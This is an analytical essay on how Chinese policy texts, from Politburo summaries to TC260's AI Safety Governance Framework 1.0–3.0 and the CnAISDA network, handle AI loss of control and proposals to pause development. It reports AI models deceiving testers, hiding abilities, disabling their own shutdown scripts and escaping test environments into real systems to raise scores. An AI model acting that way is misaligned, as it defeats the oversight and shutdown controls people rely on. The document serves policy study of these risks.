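In the same month as its analysis of Anthropic, the Fudan centre published a long report on the ethics of superintelligence. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists initiatives that have drawn attention to AI safety. The footnotes to that list cite the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement, with a link to the Chinese version of the statement. The report's six chapters are about how people should live in a "future human-machine symbiosis society", and none is about prohibition.

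This is surprising, because one of their premises could be used to argue for the ban. They think superintelligence would be a break with everything before it, not a smooth development from today's narrow systems. They also call it short-sighted to see AI as a mere tool. If they are right, tests on present models reveal little about whether a superintelligence would be safe, and the scientific consensus that the 2025 statement requires would be very hard to reach.

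Their remedy is a contract between people and machines. The system would watch continuously for "ethical frictions", suspend any conflict it could not settle, and pass it to people to decide. For instance, a hospital's AI might be required both to keep patients' records private and to warn of threats to others. If the two requirements conflicted, it would do neither until a human panel had ruled. The report's "four-valued logic" is meant to let the system leave such a question open instead of forcing a yes or no answer.

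A contract of this kind works only as long as the stronger party keeps it. Yang and colleagues recognise this problem between states, since a country that made an agreement out of necessity may withdraw once it is powerful enough. They answer that theirs is a "positive" contract, which does not begin from mutual fear. But a superintelligence would be the stronger party, and they say such systems may tend to preserve themselves. People asked for a ban because no one yet knows how to make a superintelligence that would want to honour the contract.

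Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, came closer to saying that people should not build superintelligence. In a March 2026 interview, published in English as China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), he described a path from assistants through agents and humanoid robots to superintelligence, and asked whether humanity needs or wants AI to go that way. He answered that AI "should not develop beyond the boundaries of a tool".

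Li did not propose a ban, and hoped that flexible regulation and international cooperation would be enough. He was content for AI to become a "super tool", so he might accept a system that outperformed people at nearly everything, provided it kept obeying them. The 2025 statement would prohibit such a system until the statement's two conditions were met. Li, like Gao, objects to machines that escape human control, however capable they are.

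## Policy documents and institutions: what China adopted

On 28 April 2023, five weeks after the pause letter appeared, the Politburo met to review the economy. The official summary has one sentence on AI, which tells officials to value the development of general AI, create an environment for innovation and take care to prevent risks. The leaders put development first and named no particular risk. The Chinese term for general AI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, covers both general-purpose models and AI that matches people at every task, so it is unclear whether they had in mind the kind of AI the letter was about.

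### Binding rules and political goals

Politburo summaries do not bind companies. The first binding rules for chatbots came from the Cyberspace Administration, which released a draft in April 2023 and final measures on generative AI services in July. The measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public, so a company may train a model of any size and use it internally. The conditions on training data, such as lawful sources, apply only to models that will serve the public.

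This exemption has become more important since 2023. The pacing proposals of 2026 are largely about models used inside a laboratory to help build their successors. Such a model may never reach the public, in which case China's main AI regulation does not apply to it.

Singer and colleagues found that the safety assessments under these measures concentrate on politically sensitive content. They connect the final version's call for equal emphasis on development and safety, and its looser restrictions compared with the draft, to the leadership's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. China made these changes to its main AI rule in the months just after the pause letter.

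Later Party and diplomatic texts mention danger more often, but they do not limit developers. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to always remain under human control and supports a UN institution to govern it. Weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2024 the Central Committee listed its goal of an AI safety supervision system alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, though the official explanation mentioned risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations".

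The summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. A developer could comply with all of these without slowing down. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China presented in Shanghai that July, renewed an earlier call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", in the wording of the official English version.

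China's plans for expanding AI are more specific. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which set a target of more than 70% uptake for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on AI safety governance") describes the result as a flywheel in which innovation and use drive each other, and recommends building a "safety core" into it. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission and other ministries published a further plan with eight lines of action. According to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry bulletin, these include cheaper computing power, shared open-source software, training for workers and cooperation on safety. Binding rules on chatbots that imitate people took effect the same week.

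| Text | Force | Does it limit development or release? |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo summary, April 2023 | Party guidance | Neither |
| Generative AI measures, July 2023 | Binding | Release only |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Diplomatic proposal | Neither |
| Central Committee decision, July 2024 | Party goal | Neither so far |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Guidance | Mainly release and use; a few requests affect development |
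| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Party guidance | Neither |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Diplomatic proposal | Neither |
| "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | Government policy | Neither; expands use |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Guidance | Mainly use; also asks developers to filter training data |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Joint guidelines from regulators | Use |
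| Rules on human-like chatbots, July 2026 | Binding | Release only |
| AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, July 2026 | Government policy | Neither; expands use |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Mainly use |

### How loss of control entered the framework

The three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework show most clearly how official concern developed. They come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the Cyberspace Administration. All three are guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

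TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) puts loss of control last in a long list of risks, under "ethical risks", after the danger that AI will change traditional views on employment, fertility and education. The clause describes a future in which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The Chinese wording is more cautious than TC260's own English translation, which has "there is a risk" of such a future. The Chinese means that it cannot be ruled out, as a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), translates it.

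The countermeasure that version 1.0 gives for AI seizing control does not fit the risk. An index at the end of the document matches each risk with a countermeasure, and for this one it lists emergency management for AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. That would not cover a model that escaped from its developer's servers before it was put to use.

Version 2.0 described the danger in more detail and gave it more prominence. In its scenario, AI might now make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before gathering resources and copying itself. Preventing loss of control became one of the framework's governing principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports two remedies: people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and operators should have "circuit breakers and one-click control"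 for extreme situations. It also quotes Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered this one of the most important changes because it brought existential risks into policy.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of AI's dangers as present. Its preface says AI already shows a self-accelerating trend through recursive self-improvement, and warns that the technology's speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. The framework now lists taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions as ordinary model flaws, alongside false answers and weak safeguards. A box of reported cases includes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts and models that broke out of a test and into real systems to raise their scores.

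| | 1.0, September 2024 | 2.0, September 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing principle | None on loss of control | Preventing loss of control | The same, with runaway AI agents as a prominent risk |
| Scenario | AI might one day copy itself and try to take control | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | AI already shows signs of improving itself |
| Human survival | Not mentioned | Mentioned in an expert's commentary on the new principle | Among the interests that call for prompt action |
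| Remedy | Emergency measures in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final decisions by people | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

The box names no companies. One case matches the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's servers in July, and in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a British testing environment. Chinese officials also worry about what American models could do to China. The day before TC260 released version 3.0, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger critical infrastructure. His warning makes it more likely that his article on AI risks was mainly about attacks on China rather than AI escaping its makers' control.

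Versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework also classify foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. By that standard, Amodei's plan to combine pacing with tighter chip controls would reduce one listed risk by increasing another. Version 1.0 listed this risk two years before he published the plan.

### Is there a clause for halting training?

Version 1.0 contains no such clause. The closest is a proposal to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, and to require them to have safety protections at every stage from design to maintenance. A regulator could use this as a licensing system by refusing to register unsafe systems, but the text specifies neither the threshold nor any consequence for failing to meet the requirements. Under another clause, developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear,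 biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, which affects what a model learns but doesn't limit the size or speed of training.

The circuit breakers in version 2.0 resemble the stop button that China's UN ambassador asked for in 2023. Suppose an AI agent is managing the training of a company's next model and starts to copy itself to other machines. An engineer could use the one-click control to stop the agent and the training run, but only after the copying had begun.

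Neither the governing principles nor the list of model risks in version 3.0 provides for stopping a training run, and those who explained the document on state television did not mention such a provision. Because it would probably have been the most newsworthy clause in the framework, their silence is good evidence, though not proof, that the framework has no such clause. TC260 instead calls innovative development the "first priority" and wants governance to "run alongside" the technology. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report on the priorities of version 3.0, quotes Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework. He said that supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes give innovators room to make mistakes and correct them.

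Regulators may still use the framework against companies. In an interview for state television, reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance upgraded again"), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said the framework is not mandatory but compared it to a ruler that supervisors can measure companies against. He also described a "dynamic balance", in which safety requirements become stricter as risk rises. If they became strict enough, they would slow a dangerous project. But when the interviewer raised American executives' calls to slow down and their warnings about China's lead, Wen called the argument one-sided and answered only the part about American national security.

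A stricter rule could come from the system of risk grades. Version 2.0 introduced five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a report from a European office that monitors Chinese standards. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. If that standard required developers to stop work on a model in the top grade, China would have a conditional halt. However, the published criteria are better suited to products in use than to a model still in training.

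Enforcement would need much better testing. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, told the same broadcaster that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. China is also some way from passing a general AI law. Reuters reported that Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

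In China, only companies have committed to stop development under stated conditions. Zhipu joined foreign developers in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. Signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Nobody can compel them to keep this promise.

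### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, hosted by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their history of the network, trace the idea to late 2023, when Britain and the United States set up the first government AI safety institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responding to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the idea of a Chinese counterpart.

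Several groups then competed to become China's institute, and some put up websites that presented them as the institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June, and in September he showed a UN audience a slide with a name close to the one CnAISDA uses. CnAISDA, the network that emerged, includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, all of which already worked on AI safety or policy.

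The China Center for Information Industry Development is a less obvious member. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates the semiconductor industry's association and does some work with the military sector. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development interests.

CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes, and it also advises the government. It does not test models itself, though several of its members do. Britain's institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, whereas CnAISDA appears to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. It has neither the capacity nor the authority to enforce a pause.

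CnAISDA has a tie to the government, but its exact nature is unclear. Fu Ying wrote that the network was set up "with government support" but did not name the department. Singer and colleagues thought the department might be the National Development and Reform Commission. The month after they published, on 26 July 2025, CnAISDA hosted a full session of the World AI Conference. The head of the commission's centre for innovation-driven development gave one of the opening speeches, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a report by the technology site IT之家 on company safety pledges released there. This adds some weight to the guess, but a Shanghai vice mayor also spoke, and officials often open conferences they do not sponsor.

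Singer and colleagues profile Yao, Zeng, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who all helped build CnAISDA and took part in the IDAIS dialogues. Only Yao and Zeng are known to have signed any of the appeals. Fu presented the network to the public in Paris but does not appear on its website.

She also defended open-source models on that occasion, arguing that outsiders can find their faults more easily, even if criminals can misuse them. Yoshua Bengio has warned that open-sourcing ever stronger models could lead to catastrophe.

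### Which ideas can be traced to people?

The clearest traces of the dialogues appear in the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris. It calls for the world to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, almost the same power that the Beijing dialogue had asked governments to take in 2024. It also calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds", a term from the Venice dialogue, for systems that might threaten humanity. Yao and Xue had signed both dialogue statements. The similarities are probably not a coincidence, because the texts involve the same people, share unusual terms and appeared only months apart.

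The Chinese version of that document keeps the red lines but drops the thresholds, asking only for early warning about systems that may bring catastrophic or existential risks. This makes it weaker, because without thresholds no one is obliged to measure a model and act on the result. The text is a proposal from a network of institutes, and no ministry has adopted it.

The evidence that the dialogues influenced the government's framework is weaker. Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024, six months after the Beijing dialogue and one day after the Venice meeting ended. Like the Beijing red lines, it covers self-replication and power seeking, and its proposal to register powerful systems resembles one in the Oxford statement. Participants had also briefed senior officials in Beijing in March 2024.

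But version 1.0 includes self-awareness, which is not among the red lines, and has no clause matching the red line on AI that deceives its testers. Fears of self-copying AI were common in international debate by then, and an American executive order of October 2023 had already required companies to report very large training runs. It is plausible that the dialogues' statements influenced version 1.0, but nobody has shown this, and no drafter has described using them.

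Deception appears in version 3.0, and TC260 cites industry reports as the source. By 2026 laboratories had published many cases of models deceiving testers, so the drafters did not need a scientists' statement to learn of the problem. The wording of the new principle also has a domestic source, since its list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeats Xi's July 2026 conference speech, which expanded on the Politburo summary of April 2025.

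The preface's warning about speed may also have a domestic source. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo for that session, gave a similar warning in Shanghai three months later. He is not among the known signers of the appeals. His direct access to the leadership makes him a simpler explanation for the phrase than a foreign petition, though he may have read the petitions too.

Some ideas also moved from China to the international statements. Xue led the drafting of a Chinese paper from July 2024 that called AI safety a global public good, and two months later the Venice dialogue used the same phrase in its title. Xi's demand in 2026 that AI always stay under human control repeats wording from the Chinese ethical norms of 2021.

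Singer and colleagues argue that prominent Chinese scientists made AI safety a legitimate policy subject, though one ranked below growth, by signing the 2023 extinction-risk statement and attending the Bletchley summit. They do not credit the pause letter with this effect. Their account fits the texts China adopted, which address the danger named in the statement but not the pause the letter demanded.

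### Three readings of the record

MIRI, which wants an international halt, sees the Chinese record as promising. Its memo quotes officials and scientists to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI. The quotes include Xi's call for measures against loss of control and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 about "reckless competition among countries". None of the quoted statements endorses a halt, so readers have to infer openness to one from a general willingness to cooperate.

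Framework 3.0 gives that inference some support. Its preface treats the speed of AI progress as a possible problem in itself, the premise of proposals to slow down. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) cites TC260's request for consensus guidelines on catastrophic AI risks. Version 3.0 keeps that request, and an agreement to limit training could be one such guideline. MIRI could add that governments seldom announce a concession before negotiations begin.

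MIRI quotes the warning from that preface but not the principle a page later that makes innovation the first priority. It also quotes Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar who argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should address existential risks together. In September 2026 the *Global Times* included her among the critics of Amodei's plan. She may well have favoured cooperation all along while distrusting a plan from a company whose models compete with Chinese ones. The memo is good evidence that Beijing would discuss loss of control but only weak evidence that it would accept a halt.

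Carnegie's researchers attribute the change to policy entrepreneurs, who promote an idea for years and wait for a chance to get it adopted. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng fit the description, and the founding of CnAISDA is their clearest success. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues proposed judging the four advocates' wider influence by the coming World AI Conference, which they wrote would show how seriously leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

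At the session CnAISDA hosted, CAICT and other members released a new version of the safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had made the previous December. The new version added a section on frontier risks, and CAICT promised to follow up with disclosure and testing. But the government's own action plan, from the same day, set no limits on developers.

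The dates complicate this explanation. Version 1.0 mentioned loss of control five months before CnAISDA existed, so the network cannot have caused this, although its founders might have. By 2026 the incidents alone could account for the stronger wording. The entrepreneurs are therefore most useful for explaining why Chinese officials wrote about runaway AI as early as 2024, when there was little evidence of it.

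Sheehan and Singer add that such guidance tends to become binding standards faster in China than in the United States. Standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect within about a year of version 1.0. Labelling is close to the Party's long-standing concern with information, so standards on loss of control would be better evidence that the entrepreneurs' own cause had advanced.

A third reading is that Western safety advocacy does not transfer to China because officials there start from different assumptions. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) contrasts an American debate over whether frontier AI could threaten humanity with the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers that it is powerful but governable. On that view, the response to each new danger is a better standard, and a halt looks like an admission of failure. The three versions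 of the framework fit this pattern, since each adds dangers and measures to manage them.

Chinese officials have accepted much of what Western advocates say about the danger of AI, or reached the same view independently. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework aims to protect humanity's long-term survival. TC260 then wrote human survival into the first principle of version 3.0.

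No adopted Chinese text is known to provide for a pause, a prohibition or a slower pace of AI development. The United States, where the proposal originated, has not adopted a pause either. Chinese assumptions about technology may partly explain why China has not, but the two governments are rivals that both expect to gain from AI, so each had reason to refuse a pause whatever its officials believed.
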